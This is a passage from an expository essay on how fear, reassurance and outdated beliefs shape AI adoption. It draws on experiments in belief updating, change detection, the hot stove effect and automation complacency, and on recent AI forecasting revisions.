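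The workers who felt safe therefore included some who got a lot out of AI and others who got nothing out of it. Those who got nothing had not handed any tasks over to AI, and they made up 47% of the sample, compared with 6% for the enthusiasts. The researchers think these workers' jobs are probably hard to combine with AI. Some may not have tried it on the right tasks, and the survey does not show which explanation is correct. Either way, if AI became able to do their work, they would have no daily experience with it to alert them.

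Experiments are a better way to test whether fear holds back adoption, and one with managers found a large effect. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), who are not the Merritt and colleagues who studied complacency, randomly assigned 1,995 American and British managers to watch one of three videos in November 2025. Each video lasted about two minutes.

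The control video described where the major AI companies are based and what they make. A second video, on productivity, reported among other things that programmers with AI assistants finish coding tasks 56% faster and that AI tools had made customer-support staff 14% more productive. The third video, on job losses, said that AI could automate over half the tasks in 46% of occupations, that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to their least exposed peers, and that the CEO of Ford expected AI to replace more than half of white-collar jobs in America. It ended by warning the managers that adopting AI now could put people on their own teams out of work.

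Afterwards, the managers rated how likely they were to start, expand, slow or stop their teams' use of AI over the next year, and whether they would argue for more or less of it. The job-loss video lowered intended adoption by 0.40 standard deviations and willingness to advocate for AI by 0.44. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average.

The managers wanted less AI and also planned for fewer staff, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is surprising if they think of AI as a cheaper substitute for employees, because the news that it can replace people should then make them want more of it. Demand for AI fell most among managers who had been planning to hire. Merritt and colleagues suspect that the video made managers more uncertain in general, but the beliefs they measured explain little of the change in staffing plans.

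Those beliefs better explain why managers intended to adopt less AI. About 40% of the fall in intended adoption was associated with managers seeing AI as less beneficial, and another 30% with their seeing it as riskier. The video described AI as able to do a great deal, so managers seem to have counted the harm to their staff against its benefits. But the researchers measured these beliefs only after the video, so the calculation cannot prove that the beliefs caused the fall.

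The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the managers already knew the information in it. More than 70% felt positive about AI before the experiment, and nearly three-quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week. But among managers whose teams seldom used AI, the video raised advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations.

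### Why removing a threat is different

The main result was that a threat lowered adoption by 0.4 standard deviations compared with a neutral message. This does not show that reassurance would raise adoption by a similar amount, because no manager in the study saw a video saying that jobs were safe. The productivity video presented AI positively but did not mention jobs.

Reassurance could also have had only a limited effect on these managers. Before they saw a video, only 13% expected AI to displace workers, while more than half expected it to make workers more productive. Telling them that AI would not replace their staff would mostly have confirmed what they already thought.

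Reassurance could increase AI adoption more among people who have already heard the warnings. Many workers have, so the fairest test for them might compare people who hear a warning and then reassurance with people who hear only the warning. Reassurance might restore some of the adoption that the warning discouraged. It probably would not restore all of it, because a manager who has heard the figures on early-career employment will not forget them when someone tells her not to worry.

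The effect also depends on the kind of reassurance. An employer could answer the job-loss video by promising that nobody on the team will lose their job. That would make adopting AI easier on the manager's conscience and leave the technology as attractive as before. A manager who believes that "AI cannot do your team's work" also has less to fear, but has less reason to want AI because it sounds less useful.

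### When people learn that AI can do more

*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) shows how much the belief that AI is useful can matter. The researchers surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed 1,736 responses. Most of the advisers were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations machines could do. The researchers then showed a random three-quarters of them how some or all of their estimates compared with figures from the research institute of Germany's employment agency.

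The institute calculates the percentage of each occupation's core tasks that a computer could perform. The figure is 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. More than 99% of respondents had given a lower figure for clerks, and nearly 98% had done so for their own profession.

When the advisers saw the institute's figures for all four occupations, they raised their estimates by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 for advisers. Brüll and colleagues calculate that a change in beliefs of this size raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 points, from 71%, and the share planning further staff training by about 5 points, from 76%. Plans to hire and dismiss people did not change, and the researchers found no effect on job advertisements from April to August 2025.

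Employers who learned that software could in theory do all of a clerk's tasks became more interested in AI without losing interest in employing clerks. This is partly because there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so few employers were looking to let people go. A fee schedule also fixes the price of many services, so a firm with faster clerks can earn more by taking on more clients. And German law reserves some filings for licensed advisers, which protects firms from being replaced by software.

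The institute's figures can be disputed because they give every core task equal weight and describe what is technically possible, which may leave out part of what clients pay for. Some respondents said they still needed clerks because tax advice is a "people's business." An adviser with a low estimate might have been thinking of clients who bring in unsorted receipts and want someone to explain the bill. The result on adoption holds whether or not the figures are right, because respondents were randomly assigned to see them, and those who did became more interested in AI.

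Employees can respond in the same way, even though they have more to lose. For *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They told some workers that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others the figure was 47%. Workers in both countries had typically expected AI to replace about 20% of jobs within five years and 30% or more within ten, so 14% was good news for many of them. This makes the experiment one of the closest to a direct test of whether reassurance raises adoption.

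In Japan, workers who came to expect more replacement became more willing to use AI at work, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Indeed Hiring Lab, which took part in the research, puts the increase at 4.9 percentage points for each extra point of replacement that workers expected within a year. Workers revised those one-year expectations by only about 0.03 points for every point between their own forecast and the one they read. The two forecasts shown to workers were 33 points apart. By a rough calculation, that would have left the groups about one point apart in the replacement they expected and about five points apart in their willingness to use AI, with the group shown the more reassuring forecast less willing.

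American workers also revised their forecasts, but this did not make them more willing to use AI. The more educated among them came to expect weaker demand for their work. Hiring Lab suggests that these workers need extra reassurance. Reassuring them may be kind, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would increase adoption, since Hiring Lab does not report that workers who grew more pessimistic became less willing to use AI.

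Both figures were also worded more alarmingly than in the original research. The original studies estimated how many jobs were "exposed" to automation, but Aoki and colleagues changed the word to "replaced" because they thought respondents might interpret "exposed" in different ways. They acknowledge that the new word may have made people think worse of AI.

### What could reconcile the results

One explanation is that people's responses depend on who will bear the loss. The managers in the study by Merritt and colleagues heard that their own decision could put their staff out of work. The tax advisers expected to benefit from AI themselves. Their new beliefs raised expected profit growth by 2.6 percentage points and expected wage growth by only 0.3. The Japanese workers could bear the loss themselves, but refusing to use AI would not have prevented it, and learning to use AI might have helped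 them keep up.

On this account, fear discourages adoption when adopting AI would cause the harm people fear, and encourages it when adopting AI offers some protection. Fear could encourage the claims handler to adopt AI, because her company has already bought the tool and ignoring it won't make her job safer. It might have pushed her to find out everything the tool could do, in which case her manager's remark took away a reason to learn.

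This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it by changing only who would lose and keeping the rest of the message the same. The managers watched a video about layoffs and unemployment, while the tax advisers saw a chart of automatable tasks that did not mention dismissals. The managers might not have reacted to a chart like that, and a video about unemployed clerks might have put the tax advisers off AI.

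How much people already use AI could also explain some of the differences. In Aoki and colleagues' survey, 69% of the Americans used generative AI in their private lives, compared with 31% of the Japanese, so the Japanese had more room to increase their use. The productivity video similarly helped only where teams seldom used AI. Many of the German tax firms also never used generative AI, including more than two-thirds of the smallest ones and 39% of those with more than 11 employees. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and two countries are too few to separate the possible causes.

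People may not do what they say they will. Merritt and colleagues measured intentions minutes after a video, and nobody has checked what the managers did afterward. Brüll and colleagues offered advisers who had not heard of AI tools for tax work a link to information about them, and recorded who clicked. The new beliefs raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, much less than the 9.4-point rise in plans to adopt AI. But 81% would have clicked anyway, so there was not much room for an increase.

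The best evidence on behavior comes from *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025), an experiment that gave randomly chosen German firms information about documented productivity gains from AI and about how many firms in their industry used it. The survey ran in June 2024, according to its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024). The information raised firms' expectations of what AI could do for productivity but left them as uncertain as before. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. A short message can therefore change what a firm does many months later if it reaches someone who can act on it. But this message was about how useful AI is and offered no reassurance about jobs.

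In a trial now under way, Giuntella et al. plan to give about 3,000 American workers a task such as writing or coding and record whether they use AI for it. Half will first read a reassurance that they are free to use AI or not and that their choice will not affect their pay. This may calm people who fear being judged for using AI, which is different from fearing being replaced by it.

These results suggest that the manager's reassurance was not the main reason the claims handler started using the tool. Hearing that it could not handle a medical file may have relieved her, but hearing that it could tidy up a letter gave her a use for it. Menkhoff's firms and the German tax advisers moved toward AI when they learned what it could do, and she may have done the same. That would also explain why she used it only for letters, since her manager had given her a reason not to try it on anything harder.

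## Why early beliefs about AI's limits change slowly

Suppose that in 2026 the claims handler finally starts giving the tool whole medical files. She expects it to fail, because her manager said it would and it did fail when she first tried it. If it produces a run of good drafts, how soon she changes her mind depends on how firmly she holds the old belief and whether she considers that the tool may have changed.

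### How many results it takes

Statisticians call the belief she holds before seeing new results her *prior* and the belief she ends up with her *posterior*. If each draft simply succeeds or fails, Bayes' rule comes down to a weighted average, the Beta–Bernoulli rule:

posterior mean = (S·p + successes) / (S + trials)

Here p is the success rate she expects at the start, and S is the strength of that expectation, counted in imagined trials. An S of 20 means she trusts her starting belief as much as if she had watched the tool attempt 20 files.

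Suppose her estimate starts at 5% and the new model produces a usable draft 60% of the time (both figures are invented). One success raises her estimate to about 21% if S is 5, but only to about 10% if S is 20. After n trials she will have seen about 0.6n successes, so her estimate reaches 50% when (0.05·S + 0.6n) / (S + n) = 0.5, or n = 4.5·S. At one file a week, that takes 23 files, or about five months, when S is 5, and 90 files, or nearly two years, when S is 20. After nearly two years, the insurer may well have replaced the model again.

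This slowness can be reasonable. If her manager tried the tool on 20 files before he spoke, an S of 20 is about right for the tool he tried.

### Treating a changing tool as a fixed one

The rule gives a failure from 2024 the same weight as a success from last week. This is correct for a tool whose success rate never changes, but once the insurer has replaced the model, the old failures are evidence about a different system.

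If she began with an S of 5 and gave the old model 40 files, two of which came out well, her estimate would still be 5%, but its strength would be 45. After the upgrade, she would need about 203 more files for her estimate to reach 50%. Testing the old model more thoroughly would therefore make her slower to raise her estimate for the new one.

She could avoid this by giving old results less weight as new ones come in. The simplest way is to move her estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result, counting a success as 100% and a failure as 0%. If the fraction is 0.1, she needs 17 files on average to get from 5% to 50%, however many failures she saw before the upgrade. If it is 0.05, she needs 34.

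So responding half as strongly only doubles the delay if she lets old evidence fade, but it lengthens the delay much more if she thinks the tool is fixed. When she follows the Beta–Bernoulli rule but moves only half as far as it prescribes after each result, she needs about 150 files instead of 23, and about 590 instead of 90. The main error is therefore assuming that the tool has not changed, at least for someone with a firm belief or a long history with the old model. That assumption matters less when the belief is weak. A worker whose S is 5 reaches 50% in 23 files even if she treats the tool as fixed, sooner than a colleague who lets old evidence fade but gives each new result a weight of only 0.05.

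Letting old evidence fade also has a drawback. With a weight of 0.1, her estimate would never settle, and would typically be about 11 percentage points away from the true 60% even if the tool stayed the same for years. This makes it a poor way to learn about a machine that doesn't change, such as a photocopier, but it makes more sense for software that the supplier replaces every few months.

All these figures count files she actually gives the tool, and a worker who gives it none learns nothing under either rule.

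### What people do with feedback about an AI

People seem to change their beliefs more slowly than the rule implies, even when feedback takes no effort to get. In a 7,200-trial experiment, Biswas and colleagues measured S by asking participants before each task what they would believe about the AI if its next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. Someone who expects one answer to change her mind a lot has a small S. The researchers could then compare each person's later changes of mind with the changes her own predictions implied.

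Participants changed their minds less than they had predicted they would, updating at about half the Bayesian rate. The estimate ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, depending on how the researchers handled incoherent answers. Firm prior beliefs cannot explain the whole shortfall, because the Bayesian benchmark already allowed for how firm participants said their beliefs were.

Participants' beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures, and participants did the three tasks in random order. Someone who finished one task ten points more optimistic about the AI started the next three to four points more optimistic. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as a departure from rationality. That is rather strict, because participants were dealing with what looked like one assistant, and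 guessing that one that is good at one task will be decent at another is sensible.

The experiment measured what people expect of an AI on a task they have not yet seen it try. The claims handler has already seen the tool fail at medical files, so carryover may not occur in her case. If it does, and the tool's letters have become nearly perfect, it might help her by raising her expectations of the tool on medical files too.

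In the August 2026 reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, 67.3% of reports did not change, which accounts for much of this slowness, and another 9% moved by less than five points. People were more likely to change their answer when the result surprised them, and somewhat more likely to change it after the AI failed than after it succeeded.

The participants who never changed their answer in 30 trials saw results just as surprising as everyone else's. Their final answers were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for the rest.

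Participants may repeat an answer even after their belief has changed, so the reanalysis gives a reason to doubt that people ignore most evidence and then occasionally catch up all at once. Besides rounding their answers, participants may have been tired of the same question by the thirtieth time. The data do not show whether answers stayed the same because of such habits or because participants failed to learn.

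Neither paper tests a capability jump. The AI's accuracy changed only between tasks, when participants could see that the task had changed too, so they were right to treat the AI as a fixed system within each task. It is unknown whether they would have noticed if the AI's accuracy had doubled without warning halfway through the grammar questions.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, giving participants information about the AI's accuracy did little to correct their beliefs about it. One type of AI recommendation was right 80% of the time. Participants who received the information estimated 62%, and those who didn't receive it estimated 58%, a difference that could be due to chance.

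### Conservatism, anchoring and corrected information

In 1968, Ward Edwards described the best-known demonstration of conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too slowly in response to evidence. One bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as one observation should. The half-speed updating in the AI experiment is at the mild end of that range.

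Other experiments found the opposite, with people leaping to conclusions from tiny samples. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, describe how Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reconciled the two findings. People respond mostly to how striking the evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. Suppose a coin favors either heads or tails by 70 to 30. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is better evidence that it favors heads than getting 4 in 5, because heads lead tails by four in the first case and three in the second. Most people find 4 out of 5 more convincing. Similarly, one impressive demonstration may shift a worker's opinion of AI more than a long record of moderately good results, even though the record should count for more.

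Anchoring is a different error. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each person said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65. Paying people for accuracy did not remove the effect.

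Everyone knows the wheel's number is irrelevant, so any effect it has on their answers must be a mistake. The manager's remark was relevant, so if the claims handler's estimate stays close to what he told her, she may be anchored or she may just trust his judgment. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to randomly give similar workers different starting figures and then show them all the same results.

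Withdrawing the remark might not undo its effect either. In experiments on the *continued influence effect*, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, yet many still blamed the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke. They did this less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

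This suggests that "forget what I said about the tool" would be a weak correction for the claims handler. The manager would do better to explain that the company replaced the model in March and that the new one can keep track of a whole file, so that she understands why the tool failed before and why it might not now. The comparison is loose because the paint was never in the closet, whereas the manager's statement was true when he made it. People may accept more easily that something has changed than that they were misinformed, though the fire experiments did not test this.

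### Telling a change from a lucky result

In the experiments closest to the claims handler's situation, people try to detect a change. Massey and Wu had 40 University of Chicago students watch a computer draw red and blue balls. The balls came at first from a mostly red bin, but before each draw the computer had a small chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue one. After every ball, the students estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew how different the bins were and how likely a switch was, so they could have calculated the right answer.

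People paid too much attention to the colors of the balls and too little to how much the bins differed and how likely a switch was, which Massey and Wu call *system neglect*. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the first two balls are both blue. If the bins are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw, the probability that a switch has happened is only 17%. If the bins are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, it is over 90%. Someone who estimates 60% in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second. In general, people were most prone to underreact when change was common and the signals were clear, and to overreact when change was rare and the signals were noisy.

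Massey and Wu illustrate both errors with company examples. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, a mistake that ended its dominance of the American market and contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. Xerox made the opposite mistake in the late 1980s, when it took Japanese chipmakers' move to X-ray-based manufacturing for a fundamental shift and committed significant resources to a method that did not become dominant.

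The claims handler's position is more like Schwinn's. Suppliers replace AI models often, and a usable draft is a clear sign of improvement if the old model almost never produced one. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest upgrade raised the success rate from 5% to 60%, and a 90% chance that it did nothing. A usable draft is 12 times as likely if the rate has risen, so one should raise her estimate that the tool has improved from 10% to 57%, and a second should raise it to 94%. Even with one failure between the two successes, she should think the tool has probably improved and give the next draft a slightly better than even chance of being usable.

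So someone who is looking for a change may need about three files, while someone who treats the tool as fixed could need 90. This comparison overstates the first person's advantage because it assumes she knows in advance what an improved tool would be like, and real upgrades vary in size. Her advantage also depends on her believing that a jump is possible. If she puts the chance at one in 10,000, two successes raise it only to about 1.4%. A reassurance that sounds permanent, such as "AI will never be able to do this," could do harm by pushing that starting chance close to zero.

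Practice does not reliably correct system neglect. Li and colleagues gave 240 students 20 rounds each with the same pair of bins and told them after every round when the switch had happened. Average performance did not improve, although students did get better in some of the conditions where the two bins were very different. A worker who experiences several upgrades will not necessarily become good at spotting them, especially as nobody tells her afterwards what each one changed.

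But overreaction can be the bigger danger. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found the same pattern when people forecast sales from past data, and their biases did more harm in stable environments, where they overreacted. The claims handler could do more damage by switching her whole workload to the tool after every lucky draft than by being a few months late.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

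A worker also has to decide which AI results are relevant to a medical file. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, argue that people judge this from their experience of other people. A person who fails at an easy sum will probably fail at algebra, and a person who can do algebra can surely do the sum. This inference is less reliable for AI, which can do things people find very hard and then fail at something trivial.

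One study used 414 questions from standardized math tests. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for a sample of people, and how hard people found a question had no bearing on whether ChatGPT got it right. Another 911 people then predicted whether ChatGPT would answer correctly. On average they expected it to get 80% right, which was very close to its actual score. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, so their predictions for particular questions were almost worthless.

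Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at an easy or a hard question and revised their prediction for a different question, which was always one of the hardest. The paper's estimates imply that success on a hard question raised predictions about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy question lowered them about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux describes this as overreacting to "both hard successes and easy mistakes."

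In 2024, the claims handler saw an AI tool make up a clause when it should have copied one from a policy. Any trainee can copy a clause correctly, so the tool must have seemed hopeless at anything harder. Its later success with letters would do little to change this impression, because letters are easy too. If she saw it handle a difficult file, she might change her mind abruptly, and perhaps overestimate it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model of AI adoption, firms that judge AI by human standards similarly adopt it later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that people still do better.

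How hard a task is for people may better predict how well AI does it in other kinds of work, or with newer models. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate fell only gently as written tasks got longer, while on METR's software tasks it fell steeply. Length is not the same as difficulty, but these results suggest that a worker's sense of which tasks will be hard for AI could be nearly useless in one job and quite good in another. Fewer than a quarter of the people who predicted ChatGPT's answers had ever used it, and regular users may have learned not to expect it to fail where a person would.

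### Outdated pictures of an updated tool

Regular users build up a mental model of where a tool fails, and an upgrade can make that model wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using an online game in which workers sorted objects with help from an AI named Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they chose to have the object checked perfectly instead. Always accepting Marvin's answer would earn nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning when to overrule it.

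Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, it now made mistakes on only some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and these players did better. For others, the mistakes moved to new kinds of object. These players did worse than those whose Marvin had not improved, because they kept trusting it where it had become unreliable.

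Bansal and colleagues were writing about machine-learning models that predict things like hospital deaths and loan defaults. When they retrained simple models of this kind on more data, accuracy rose, but the new version correctly predicted only 40% to 76% of the cases the old one had got right, depending on the task and method.

The game also shows why new abilities are easier to miss than new errors. A player who trusted Marvin on an object it now got wrong lost 16 cents immediately, but a player who kept overruling it on large blue squares, which it now got right, earned as much as before and saw no sign that she could have earned more. The better results in her group therefore don't prove that players noticed the improvement. Some may never have worked out the blue-square rule, and lost money less often only because Marvin made fewer mistakes.

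At work, the claims handler would quickly hear about a new error in her letters, perhaps from an angry customer. The tool's new ability to read files would cause her no trouble, so she might not notice it. As the tool is upgraded, she could therefore keep track of its errors but fall behind on what it can do.

Even a worker who knows about an upgrade may be unable to tell what it changed. Hatherley calls this problem *update opacity*, meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has altered a system's reasoning or behavior. In one of his examples, a doctor enters the same details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot assume the second diagnosis is right just because it came from the newer version.

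In another example, two hospitals use nominally the same system, but each has updated it on its own patients, and the two copies give different results. Similarly, one office worker may say that AI still can't summarize a contract while another says that it can, and both can be right because the first has an older model under the same product name. Hatherley discusses remedies such as explanations that compare the old and new versions, and updates designed to preserve what users have learned, but thinks that each has significant limitations.

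### When experts revise late

People who follow AI for a living have also underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

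In November 2026, two well-known forecasting groups moved their predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. All of the update's authors now thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down a great deal. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW (November 2026). Croxton (2026) covered the new forecasts for the defense news site Defense One in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

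These revisions may reflect conservative updating or anchoring on an early date, but their lateness alone proves neither, because the evidence may also have come late. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. Bringing the dates forward in February would have meant going against the best measurement available. The November revision was based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and nobody could have had that estimate a year or two earlier.

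Todd also attributes his misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two. This is reasonable when a forecaster cannot tell which trend will continue, but the forecasts will be too low if the faster one does. He also had not fully appreciated that when benchmark scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both problems, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

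A better sign of underreaction is a series of revisions in the same direction. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any change they could predict. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again, and its November update moved them much earlier.

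Three moves in the same direction suggest a pattern, but if each was equally likely to go either way, all three would match by chance a quarter of the time. The updates also concern somewhat different milestones. Telling whether the forecasters were anchored to their earlier dates or were responding to evidence that arrived late would require a longer record, or an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters different starting dates. The forecasters did at least publish dates that could turn out to be wrong and revisit them every few months, whereas the claims handler has never written down what she thinks the tool cannot do.

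## Why people stop testing and checking AI

Testing an AI tool for new abilities takes time, and most tests find nothing new. To learn whether the tool can handle medical files yet, the claims handler would have to run some files she has already decided through it and compare its drafts with her decisions, while new claims piled up. Skipping the test is sometimes the right choice, depending partly on how likely it is that the tool has changed. Reassurance can make a change seem less likely than it is.

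### How often to test

Suppose the insurer tests the tool every T months. Each test costs c, so testing costs c/T a month. In any month there is a chance h of a jump that matters to the claims department. Until someone notices it, the insurer loses L a month, for example because staff keep doing by hand what the tool could do. A jump can come at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. This adds an expected loss of hLT/2 a month:

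cost per month ≈ c/T + hLT/2

More frequent testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(hL))

Suppose a test costs $2,000, an unnoticed jump costs $10,000 a month, and jumps come about once a year, so h is 1/12. (All three figures are invented.) The insurer should then test every 2.2 months, at a total cost of about $1,830 a month.

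Now suppose reassurance convinces the insurer that such jumps come only once in ten years, so it estimates h as 1/120. The best interval then seems to be 6.9 months, and the insurer expects to pay about $580 a month. If jumps really come once a year, it pays about $3,180 a month.

Warnings can be just as expensive. If alarming news makes jumps look ten times as likely as they are, the insurer will test every three weeks and again pay about $3,180 a month, this time mostly for tests that find nothing. But it should soon realize its mistake, because its 17 or so tests a year will find only about one jump. The reassured insurer runs fewer than two tests a year and has nearly a one in three chance of finding nothing in its first 14 months, which would seem to confirm that it was right to relax.

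The formula assumes that jumps arrive at a steady rate and that a test always detects them. It also adds up the losses when several jumps come between the same two tests. If a second jump adds no cost until the insurer notices the first, the monthly costs are about $1,770 with the right belief and $2,690 with the wrong one.

Cheaper tests would help more than correcting beliefs about how often AI capabilities jump. Suppose the claims handler could test the AI on one old file in a few minutes, at a cost of $50. Even an insurer that wrongly expected one jump a decade would then test about every five weeks. Its true cost would be about $500 a month, well below what the correctly informed insurer pays with its $2,000 test. In practice the saving would be smaller, because a good model can fail on any one file, so a single trial would miss some real improvements.

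AI also improves gradually. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, a company that tests once a year would find models completing tasks about ten times as long as at its last test. If it tested every 2.2 months, the tasks would be only about 1.5 times as long. AI may improve more slowly on an insurer's files than on METR's software tasks.

All of this takes the insurer's point of view. The claims handler spends her own time on a test, while most of the savings go to her employer. She might also worry that she would lose her job if the test succeeded. A test would give her an earlier chance to retrain or look for other work, but that matters to her only if she thinks she might need it, and her manager has told her she won't.

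### The learning trap

The claims handler never gives the tool a medical file because she expects it to fail, so she never sees it succeed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general version of this problem the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People who repeat what has worked and drop what has not become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, even if they don't dislike risk or change.

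Suppose 100 claims handlers each try an AI tool on two medical files and abandon it if both drafts are bad. If the tool succeeds 60% of the time, about 16 of them will see two failures and stop using it, so they won't find out that they underestimated it. About 36 will see two successes and expect too much, but they will keep using the tool and soon lower their expectations when it fails.

An upgrade can leave almost everyone with an outdated opinion of AI. If the 2024 model succeeded only 5% of the time, about 90 of the 100 handlers would have seen two failures and rightly given up. When a much better model arrives, all 90 still hold the same opinion, and none of them is testing it. The other ten, who happened to get a good draft from the weak model, are the most likely to notice the improvement. They could tell the rest, so the problem is smaller in an office where people talk about what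 they have tried.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people learn slowly or imprecisely, or remember their results less reliably. A claims handler who forgot her bad experience with the tool would try it again. But forgetting also sends people back to options that really are bad. A retest on a fixed date gives the tool another try too, and wastes only one test if the tool is still bad.

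Surveys are consistent with this account but do not prove it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped, while 86% admitted that they were not using AI tools to their full potential. Some of the 62% may have formed their opinion without trying the tools much, but others may have tried them on hard work and been disappointed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls a similar gap a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could work more independently than people let them. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it sells those models.

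A person who supervises an AI may not learn how good it is, either. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, 2023) models a decision maker who oversees a machine on a series of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine's recommendation was right only if she performs the biopsy. If she decides against it, her opinion of the machine does not change.

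The doctor in the model updates her beliefs sensibly whenever she learns something, but under some conditions she never finds out whether she or the machine is better. She keeps listening to the machine and overruling it indefinitely. The missing feedback can sometimes also lead her to believe that the machine is better when it isn't.

Some insurance decisions are like this. When the tool flags a claim as suspicious, the handler learns whether it was right if she orders an investigation, but probably never finds out if she pays the claim. The tool is easier to check on medical files, because she could have it draft a decision on a file she has already settled and compare it with her own, at no risk to the customer.

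### Complacency about errors

People stop checking automated systems for errors, even though the output arrives whether or not they look for it. That should make checking for errors easier to keep up than testing for new capabilities. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic demonstration. Its 40 participants did four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

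For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation kept changing.

Participants watched for malfunctions very well when that was their only task, however reliable the automation was. Their monitoring lapsed when they had other work to do at the same time. This matters for the claims handler, who reads the tool's letters between phone calls.

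The experiment compared automation that failed at a steady rate with automation whose failure rate changed. People can get used to a machine that fails at a steady rate, not only to one that rarely fails. An office AI tool may be closer to the steady condition, since it may behave much the same for months between upgrades. But participants spent only 20 minutes at a simulator, and they could not lose a customer or a job by missing a failure.

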